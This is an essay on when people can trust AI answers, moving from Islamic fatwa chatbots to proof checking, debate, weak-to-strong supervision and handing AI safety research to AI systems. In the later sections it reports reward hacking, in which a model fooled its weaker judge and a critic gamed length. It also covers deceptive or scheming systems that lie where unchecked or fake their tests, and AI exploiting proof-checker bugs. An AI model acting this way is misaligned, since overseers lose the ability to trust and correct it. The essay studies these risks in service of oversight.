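Suppose it declines 90% of the questions that the manual doesn't cover, and mistakenly declines 5% of those that it does. It gives 780 answers, of which 58, or 7.4%, are wrong. If it were instead 99% accurate on the covered questions but never declined a question, 20.8% of its answers would be wrong. Testing accuracy on covered questions alone would miss most of these errors, so testers should also ask questions that the manual doesn't answer.

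### Summarising several scholars

A follower of Sistani must act on Sistani's fatwa whatever other scholars say. A summary of several scholars' views therefore helps him mainly when Sistani has only advised precaution, without issuing a fatwa, and the follower wants to turn to the next most learned jurist. He still has to find out who that is.

A good summary can create a new problem for a Sunni layperson. Once the chatbot tells her that scholars disagree, al-Ghazali would no longer let her follow whichever scholar she likes.

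Ahmad argues that chatbots tend to hide disagreement by giving one fluent answer where the legal tradition accepts several. To a user, an invented ruling, a weak hadith and a well-established but disputed opinion may look equally authoritative. He also warns that systems may blend Sunni and Shi'i law, or different Sunni schools, without telling the user.

‘Ayyad worries that AI will combine opinions from different contexts into a conclusion that no qualified scholar would accept. The man who asked al-Qarafi about pig hair risked this too, but he knew which school each opinion came from. A chatbot user may not know that she is mixing schools. She can reduce the risk by naming her school in the question and asking for the source of each opinion.

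### What tests have found

In a study in the Journal of Digital Islamicate Research, Wahid asked five Islamic chatbots 80 questions on Islamic law. The questions varied in how much thinking they required, on a scale teachers use to separate remembering a fact from harder tasks such as evaluating an argument. He rated the answers on clarity, reasoning, textual evidence and method. He judged accuracy by the standards of two early legal traditions, one that kept close to transmitted reports and one that gave more room to reasoning.

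The chatbots varied a good deal, but none earned the rating "Trusted Educational Output". They misattributed verses and hadiths, oversimplified the law and gave inconsistent answers. These chatbots were designed for Islamic questions, so their errors show that an Islamic name or a religious persona is not evidence of competence.

Holm ran a much smaller test in *Ethical AI in Islamic Studies*. She put three questions each to three general chatbots and to Usul.ai, which searches a library of Islamic texts before answering, and scored every answer from 0 to 3.

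| System | Alcohol and non-Muslims | Reach of Hanafi rulings | "Seek knowledge even unto China" | Total out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usul.ai | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| ChatGPT | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Mistral's Le Chat | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Three questions marked by one person can't establish a ranking of the models, and the companies have since released newer ones. But one result shows why a citation isn't enough to justify trusting an answer. When asked whether Islamic law lets non-Muslims in a Muslim-majority country drink alcohol, ChatGPT said yes, under certain conditions, and DeepSeek said no. Both cited the same book, Ibn Qudama's *al-Mughni*. A layperson who saw only one of the answers would have seen a respected source cited for it, but would have had to read the passage to find out whether it supported the answer.

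*Failure Modes for Large Language Models in Islamic Legal Reasoning* sorts such errors into six categories. Each pairs a concept from classical jurisprudence with a known kind of machine-learning failure, and the paper derives criteria for testing each one. The approach is promising because jurists have already graded much of what a model needs to get right. For example, they distinguish definitive evidence from evidence that only makes a ruling probable. As in other calibration tests, a tester could check whether a chatbot sounds less certain about rulings that rest on the weaker evidence.

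*Artificial Reasoning and Islamic Law* (Omran, Hassan and Hassan, 2026) reviewed the research and found that models do better on tasks with fixed rules, such as calculating the shares of an inheritance. Extra training and access to source texts have made them more accurate at this. They do worse at analogy, which requires a jurist to identify the reason for a ruling before extending it to new cases. For example, wine is forbidden because it intoxicates, so a jurist can extend the ban to other intoxicants. The review cites IslamicLegalBench, a 2026 benchmark on which models were weak at both finding and applying such reasons, and often made things up.

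They conclude that language models cannot weigh evidence or reconcile competing opinions, because they reproduce patterns of reasoning statistically. The test results support this conclusion about the models tested, but they don't establish a permanent limit. Similar systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so researchers need to test current models before saying what AI can't do in law. Legal ability will be harder to demonstrate, because no program can check a fatwa the way it can check a proof.

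### Accuracy or religious standing

Some objections to AI fatwas would disappear if the system never made a mistake, while others would remain. Dar al-Ifta raises both kinds in its ruling. It says that "no current applications" have the flexibility of a qualified mufti, so it could drop that objection if a better system were built. But it also requires a mufti to be a legally accountable Muslim, and a chatbot would not meet that condition by becoming more accurate.

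**Accountability.** A mufti answers to God for what he tells people. Dar al-Ifta quotes the thirteenth-century jurist al-Nawawi, who reports the saying that a mufti signs on God's behalf. ‘Ayyad objects that AI carries no such responsibility. The objection is mainly about standing, since even a flawless chatbot would not be accountable to God. It also bears on accuracy, because a person who fears God's judgement has a reason to check his answer or say that he doesn't know.

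An institution could take on part of the responsibility. If a fatwa council writes 500 answers and its chatbot shows users one of them word for word, the council has issued the fatwa. But if the chatbot writes a new answer each time, no jurist sees it before the user does, and the council can vouch only for how the system usually behaves. Ahmad points out that responsibility is then spread among developers, institutions and the people who chose the data, and that users may have nobody to appeal to.

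**The questioner's circumstances.** Jordan's religious authorities warn that AI cannot understand a person's particular situation, whereas a mufti asks questions before he answers (Alanbat News's *Jordanian Islamic Authority Warns Against AI-Driven Religious Edicts*). This objection is about accuracy, and it can apply to human scholars too. Omran and colleagues report al-Juwayni's view that even a skilled legal theorist is not permitted to give fatwas without practical experience, because he might misunderstand the case.

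People often leave out important details when they consult chatbots, as Bean and colleagues found with medical questions. An experienced mufti may notice what is missing, although a chatbot can ask questions too, and a mufti on the telephone knows little more than his caller tells him. Missing details matter more for some questions than for others. The ruling on a nasal spray depends on a few facts about the spray, but whether a husband's angry words amounted to a divorce may depend on exactly what he said, what he meant and how people around him use the phrase. ‘Ayyad fears that someone will read on a screen that a divorce has taken effect and act on it at once.

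**The chain of teachers.** About Islam's *Can AI Be Used for Islamic Fatwas and Fiqh?* (2025) rests its objection on *isnad*, the chain of narrators through which reliable scholars pass on knowledge. A chain supports accuracy by letting others see where a report came from and who might have got it wrong. A chatbot that links to a numbered ruling in a manual can do the same, but one that answers from its training usually can't. A chain also establishes a scholar's standing by showing that they learned from people who were themselves scholars, and even a perfectly accurate database would lack that standing.

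Meerangani and colleagues add that AI has no intention or awareness of God. This objection, too, would apply to a system that was always right. A secular user has no reason to care about it, but a Muslim who regards following a fatwa as an act of obedience may reasonably want the fatwa to come from someone who was also trying to obey God.

### Where scholars are out of reach

Ahmad writes that chatbots lower barriers of language, money and access to institutions. A convert who reads no Arabic, knows no other Muslims and lives in a town without a mosque may have no scholar to ask, and advice to consult a qualified human is useful only if he can find one.

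Jurists have relaxed their conditions for this reason before. Fazal recounts that up to the eleventh century legal theorists generally required a mufti to be a mujtahid. In the thirteenth century Ibn al-Salah let a muqallid give fatwas where nobody better qualified was available. Ibn Daqiq al-‘Id went further, arguing that strict requirements would cause hardship and that a mufti need only be upright and know his school's rulings. Such a mufti mostly passed on what others had worked out, as a chatbot does when it finds a known ruling. But both jurists relaxed the requirement of learning, and Ibn Daqiq al-‘Id still required uprightness.

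Sistani's rules for people without access to a jurist also help the convert. If he can't obtain the most learned jurist's fatwa, he may follow the next most learned. Suppose he has already prayed for a year as a chatbot taught him. In *Islamic Laws*, Sistani accepts acts performed without following a jurist if they were in fact correct or match the fatwas of a jurist the person could now follow.

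Even the convert's faulty prayers may count if he had a valid excuse for his ignorance and the faults didn't affect an essential part of the prayer. A note in the handbook gives the example of a person who relied on something he wrongly thought was authoritative. The convert fits this description well. A man who knew his jurist forbade relying on AI would have a much weaker excuse.

A chatbot in such a place may be most useful for reaching a scholar. It can help the convert put his question clearly, translate it and find a fatwa office that answers by email. Until he gets a reply, he can follow a ruling that the chatbot has quoted from a known manual, and choose the more cautious option where it finds none.

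### "Digital taqlid"

In *Against Algorithmic Authority*, Anam (2025) objects more generally to what he calls "digital taqlid", which is accepting an AI system's output as authoritative without examining the data, logic or evidence behind it. He thinks people who do this are exactly like the muqallid, because both can repeat an answer but have done nothing to work it out themselves.

His remedy is *tahqiq*, al-Ghazali's practice of verifying things for oneself. He wants users to treat the output as raw material, doubt every claim in it, check the claims against primary sources, and then think until they understand the matter. This would suit a student of law well, but the fasting woman can't fully follow it because she lacks the training to assess the primary sources. As al-Kiranawi argued against Ibn Qayyim, she would end up relying on whoever told her what the sources meant.

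Al-Ghazali didn't ask it of her either, since he required ordinary people to follow a mujtahid in matters of law. Anam himself notes that al-Ghazali aimed his fiercest criticism of taqlid at philosophers such as al-Farabi and Ibn Sina, whom he accused of imitating Aristotle while claiming to reason independently. The modern equivalent would be an imam who could check a chatbot's fatwa but copies it into his sermon without reading it.

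The charge still applies to the fasting woman in a weaker form, since al-Ghazali expected laypeople to choose their imam on evidence. If she follows a chatbot because it came with her phone and writes well, her mistake is that she has no good reason to think it reliable. Lacking the proof of its ruling is not the mistake, since she would lack the proof of a mufti's ruling too.

### Which conditions AI systems meet

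Omran and colleagues list the qualifications of a mujtahid, drawing on the twentieth-century jurist Muhammad Abu Zahra. The table applies the main qualifications, along with the mufti's accountability, to AI.

| Condition | Current systems | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Command of Arabic | Largely met | Models can translate and summarise legal texts |
| Knowledge of the Qur'an and hadith | Failed in tests | Wahid's five chatbots misattributed both |
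| Skill in analogy | Failed in tests | Models were weak at finding the reason for a ruling |
| Awareness of social context | Partly met | A model knows little about the user beyond what she tells it |
| Recognising one's own competence | Not shown | Chatbots often sound equally sure of settled and disputed rulings |
| Moral integrity | Undefined | The law places no duties on a chatbot that it could keep or break |
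| Accountability | Undefined | A fatwa council can answer for texts it has approved, but the system can't |

The Fiqh Academy has recommended a study of whether AI could have legal personality, so jurists may eventually settle some of the undefined entries. But even a favourable decision would not show that an AI system's rulings were correct.

Most of these conditions apply to the person who derives a ruling, so they matter much less when a chatbot only finds an existing one. The fasting woman's jurist has already met them. She still needs to know that the quoted ruling is his, that it is current and that it covers her kind of spray, but she can ask his office without knowing any law.

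## When no human expert can check the answer

If the patient can't judge a chatbot's answer about her two medicines, she can ask her pharmacist, and the pharmacist can ask a specialist. Islamic jurists and philosophers both rely on such experts. Sistani's layperson finds the most learned jurist by asking scholars who can recognise him, and Goldman's novice consults meta-experts. If an AI system knew more about a field than every human in it, nobody would be well placed to vouch for it.

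People would gradually lose the ability to check an AI system's answers. A scholar can often recognise someone more learned than himself, because following a good argument is easier than finding one. Similarly, a pharmacologist who would never have thought of a particular drug interaction may see that it is real once an AI system points it out. Non-experts have less reason to rely on her word as the system gives more answers that she can't follow even with help.

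Tests are also unreliable here, because someone has to supply the correct answers. Suppose the best pharmacologists get 90% of the hardest yes/no questions right, and testers score AI systems against their answers. A system that had learned to reproduce those answers, mistakes included, would be right 90% of the time but score 100%. It would rank above a system that was always right, which would score only 90%.

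### Bostrom's principle

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what people should do if an AI system far surpassed them in almost every field. According to the EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference*, his answer was that humanity should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than people's. This is Raz's argument about authority, with all of humanity in the place of the less reliable person.

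The principle is based on what the system believes, but people can see only what it tells them. Suppose a system knows the right answer to 99% of yes/no questions in a field and human experts know 90%. If the system deliberately gives the opposite of what it believes one time in five, its answers are right only 79.4% of the time, and people would do better to ask the experts. So the principle assumes that the system tries to tell the truth. Guerrero's worry about experts fully applies here, because a large advantage in knowledge also makes lies easy to hide.

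Bostrom applied the principle to the choice of an AI system's values. People would describe the values they wanted in general terms and let the system work out the details. But the system would then have to be honest before anyone had settled what it should value. It would help to have evidence about its answers that doesn't depend on its honesty or on a human who knows as much as it does.

### Proofs that a program can check

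Mathematics has evidence of this kind. Lean is a language in which people, and now AI systems, write mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can read. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. The check doesn't depend on how the author found the proof or whether the author is honest, so a reader who relies on it doesn't have to trust the author. She does have to trust the kernel and know exactly which statement it checked.

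On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He worked on it with Claude, the company's model. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Alpöge released no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading that many pages at one a minute, eight hours a day, would take 521 days.

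Eight days earlier the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out four questions to ask about any Lean proof written by AI, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the statement in the code match the theorem people care about?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement, and not a slightly different one?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the checker?

Within a day, volunteers had answered all four questions in the proof's favour, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the result. Dozens of people compiled the code. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) lists 175,187 modules that compiled without error and finds that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved the intended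 theorem.

In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, and that some people wondered whether an AI system might exploit one instead of finding a real proof. He has not seen a system do so unless someone asked it to. Lean's developers responded by encouraging more people to write checkers, so that a false proof would have to get past several unrelated programs. There are now 36. Breitner also wrote a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound. As with credentials, people still have to take something on trust, but here it is small programs and old axioms that many people have tried to break.

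### What a human still has to read

No proof checker can verify that a statement means what people think it means. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. It looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made the theorem easier to prove would be worse. If the author had written "*n* equals 3" instead, the code would compile and the proof would be valid, but it would cover only a case that mathematicians had settled long before.

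The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case. Its formal statement is short and belongs to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts in number theory had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll had published a formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) more than a year before the proof, so nobody could suspect Claude or Anthropic of choosing a convenient wording.

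Other theorems need much more reading. An AI system from the company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. He also looked at the 290 papers in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came "with Lean code" could easily have assumed so.

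A check of the code may also fail to support the written proof that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not correspond to the written version. A mathematician who studies the written argument therefore can't count the Lean check in its favour, although the mismatch doesn't make the formal proof wrong.

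A layperson usually can't understand even the short statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so she still relies on number theorists. But the method lets them check an answer they otherwise couldn't, because they only have to read a few definitions, which they are competent to do, instead of 17 million lines that no human could master.

Formal proof works only when someone can state the question formally and the answer follows from agreed axioms. Whether two medicines are safe together depends on how the liver and kidneys handle them, and there are no axioms for that. A program could prove that a pharmacy's database contains no warning about the pair, but not that the database is correct.

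### Debate before a less able judge

For questions that no program can settle, some researchers want AI systems to check each other in front of a human. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 and called it debate. Two equally able systems defend opposing answers, and each sees and attacks the other's arguments. A judge who knows less than either system picks the winner. If developers use debate in training, the winner gets the reward.

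The judge doesn't have to understand the whole subject. Suppose one system argues from 40 studies that two drugs are safe together, and its opponent replies that the largest study excluded everyone with kidney disease. The judge only has to open that study to see which system is right. Proponents of this method hope that every false answer has a weak point of this kind, and that an equally able opponent will find it.

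On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician, Ravi Vakil, posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI, and one expert had been reading it for months. Torres reports that about eight hours later, Vakil added a note that several people had told him about problems they had found with help from AI models. A mathematician can examine a reported problem much faster than she can find one by reading 940 pages.

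In the early experiments, researchers often let the debaters read a text that they hid from the judge. Short debates of this kind did not help human judges in 2022. Debate did better in later studies that compared it with "consultancy", in which a single system argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges in experiments from 2023 and 2024 were less accurate under consultancy than under debate, and notes that an ordinary person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as a judge under consultancy. The comparison is a little unfair to chatbots, since the experimenters had told the consultant to defend the wrong answer half the time. Debate helped less when the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

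*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes an experiment in which one copy of a strong model proposed solutions to programming and logic problems, a second copy criticised them, and a weaker model judged whether they were correct. The judge could see each problem in full. The researchers scored each judge on how well it recognised both right and wrong solutions. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models and made no difference in the other two. The scores rose mainly because the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions.

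Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the pairings where debate failed, the judge tended to report the objection as one more opinion, like a patient who hears two advisers disagree and checks neither. Elasky and colleagues accept that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result fits the earlier evidence that an explanation is useful when it contains something the listener can check.

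Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debate helped human judges more than weaker AI models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific topics, in three turns each of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy barely changed it (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

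The human judges were right 57.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between the two answers. The percentages suggest that about 92 people judged these debates, too few for that difference to be reliable. Debate seems to have corrected false beliefs without making people good judges. Groups of judges whose votes the researchers weighted reached 65.3%.

Debate may do more good during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model deciding which solutions to reward. Without debate, the model learned to write solutions that fooled the judge, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When a critic attacked each solution before the judge decided, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without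 the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it according to the true answers. Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap between the weak judge and a perfect one:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45.

But in early runs the critic also learned to fool the judge. It wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit each criticism to 150 words, which also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors properly.

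Both of debate's requirements become harder to meet as AI systems improve. The opponent has to find the error, but two copies of the same model may miss the same errors. The judge then has to recognise a good objection, but a very able system may be just as good at inventing bad objections that sound right. Elasky and colleagues mention a 2025 comparison of four kinds of oversight in which debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method worked less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

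### From questions people can check to questions they can't

A user might reason more simply that because the system has been right whenever anyone could check it, it is probably right when nobody can. People make this sort of inference constantly. For example, a car owner who has seen a mechanic's repairs work believes him about a noise she can't identify.

The strength of the inference depends on how similar the questions experts can check are to the ones they can't. If experts check 1,000 of a system's answers and find no errors, the 95% upper bound on its error rate for questions of that kind is about 0.3%. For questions the experts can't check, this record gives no bound unless there is some reason to expect the system to behave the same way on them.

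An AI that is accurate on questions people can check may be less accurate on questions they can't. The questions people can't check are usually harder. Training may also have rewarded true answers where a program could score them, but persuasive answers where only a human could. And a deceptive system would mislead people where they couldn't catch it.

Some researchers study how far training carries over by having a weak AI model supervise a strong one. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the best-known experiment, which Burns and colleagues published in 2023. They trained a model of about GPT-2's ability on a task and had it answer new questions. They then trained a much stronger model, of about GPT-4's ability, on those answers, including the wrong ones. The strong model did considerably better than its supervisor, which it could not have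 done if it had only learned to copy.

Researchers measure this as the share of the gap that the strong model recovers. If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the strong model scores 90% when trained on correct answers, and it scores 78% when trained on the supervisor's answers, it has recovered

(78 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 60%

of the gap. A common explanation, which *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops mathematically, is that the strong model already has much of the knowledge it needs, and the supervisor's answers mainly draw it out.

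This gives some hope that people could train a system to answer questions beyond their own ability. But much depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. If they follow no pattern, the strong model can't predict them and learns the correct pattern instead. If the supervisor always errs in the same direction, the strong model can learn the error too. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this in a simplified setting, where the strong model improves at first, then stalls at a limit that depends on its supervisor's bias. Human supervisors are biased in this sense, since they reliably prefer answers that flatter them or sound confident.

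The gains may also fail to carry over to new subjects. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) examines whether a strong model that learns to score answers by how much people would prefer them, and does well on familiar data, still does well when the preferences shift. People who relied on a system for questions beyond their own ability would need it to handle that kind of shift.

In these experiments, the researchers knew the right answers and could score the strong model, which people could not do with a superhuman adviser. Researchers can imitate that harder situation by having untrained people supervise a system on questions that experts can answer, and asking the experts to score the results only at the end. If the method works for amateurs supervising a system on medicine, it may also work for doctors supervising a system that knows more than they do.

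Testers could also hide the fact that they can check the answer. They might ask a system to predict the results of a finished but unpublished drug trial. To the system, the question would look like one that nobody could check yet.

### Waiting for the outcome

Anyone can check some answers by waiting for the outcome, as in Goldman's eclipse example. No grandmaster can refute a modern chess program's moves, but any spectator who knows the rules can see who won. Forecasting tournaments would work just as well for a system that outperformed every human forecaster.

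Experiments produce outcomes sooner. Suppose an AI system designs 50 new catalysts, chemists make them, and 45 speed up the intended reaction. The chemists then have good reason to try the 51st, even if nobody understands the designs.

The chemists have to choose the right outcome to measure, though. A system might design a drug that lowers blood pressure in a three-month trial but damages the kidneys over ten years. The trial would confirm the predicted drop in blood pressure, but patients would still be worse off. Nobody would know to check the kidneys without understanding how the drug works.

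Waiting to see whether an AI's answer works is useless when the first mistake would be disastrous. A chemist can throw away a catalyst that doesn't work, but if an AI system gives bad advice on how to keep its more powerful successor under human control, people may find out only when they can no longer correct the mistake.

### Handing safety research to AI systems

Research on AI safety is therefore a hard case for all these methods. Many of its questions are too vague to state in Lean, the best human experts disagree on some of its judgements, and some of its results would come too late. Yet AI systems already do a growing share of this research. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists four kinds of argument that a developer might give for the safety of its system. One, meant for systems much more powerful than those of the time, is deference to credible AI advisers.

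Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* sets several conditions for deferring to AI systems when no human expert can check their answers. It describes a hypothetical company that hands AI systems almost all the work of designing their successors, dealing with outside threats and deciding on strategy. The company does this because it would fall behind its competitors if it insisted on checking everything and they didn't.

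- **No scheming.** The systems must not be pursuing hidden aims while pretending to share their developers' aims.
- **Effort where nobody can check.** They must try as hard to get a vague philosophical question right as they would on a programming task with a known answer.
- **Good judgement.** They should match top human experts at safety research and at making decisions when feedback is poor or absent.
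- **Stability.** They must keep these qualities while doing work that would take people decades.
- **Correction.** They must continue to accept correction from some group of people, who keep the decisions about humanity's long-term future.

The post also recommends handing over to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, because weaker systems are easier to oversee and less likely to be schemers.

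Developers would test for these qualities by watching how the systems behave, so they would again have to use work they can check to judge work they cannot. Redwood Research accepts that such tests show little if the systems are faking, can tell that they are being tested, or have been tampered with. It mostly assumes that someone has solved these problems separately, and argues that good test results would still have to carry over to work unlike anything in the tests.

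The first systems wouldn't have to be perfect if they could improve the next ones. The post calls this hope a "Basin of Good Deference". Suppose each generation has a 2% chance of producing a successor that people shouldn't trust. After ten generations, the chance that every successor has been trustworthy is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. If the risk starts at 2% and each generation halves it for the next, that chance is about 96%. Goldman's mechanic who recommends another mechanic starts a similar chain, but the car owner can see whether the second mechanic's repairs work.

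The post describes the risks of a rushed handover as huge and says that having more time would be much better. It states with fair confidence that something like the basin exists, but leaves uncertain how hard it is to get into. It tentatively estimates that the first systems, if they are good enough, would have a more than 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead over competitors. That estimate excludes the chance that the first systems are not good enough, which a developer would find hardest to judge.

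Critics also object that nobody can safely test whether a system would abuse real power, because the test would require giving it that power, and a failed test would cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. They add that a system might do every six-month project honestly and misbehave only once people let it design its successor. Supporters of handing over reply that such a plan would have to appear somewhere in the system's reasoning, where researchers might detect it, but they don't claim that researchers can do this reliably yet.

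Another objection is that a system good at vague, conceptual questions would also be better at deceiving people, and would speed up the development of more dangerous systems. Supporters answer that AI companies will build powerful systems anyway, and that it is better for AI to become good at safety research while it is still relatively weak than to wait for stronger systems that are harder to trust.

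Disagreement among experts is also a problem, because if the best human researchers can't agree on how to make AI safe, they can't agree on whether a system's plan is good. Redwood Research expects that experiments would settle many of these disputes and that AI systems could pursue several approaches at once. Pursuing several approaches would help less, though, if the systems all shared a mistaken assumption.

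A company need not hand everything over at once. It could let AI systems run experiments whose results people can repeat, and keep the choice of strategy for itself until it had better evidence. The decision is hard when competitors are close behind and that evidence is still missing. Ibn Taymiyya allowed a scholar who was short of time to follow someone whose learning others had established, but only for as long as the shortage lasted. The company has no such assurance about its AI systems, and if it could slow down, or agree with its rivals to do so, it could not use lack of time as an excuse.
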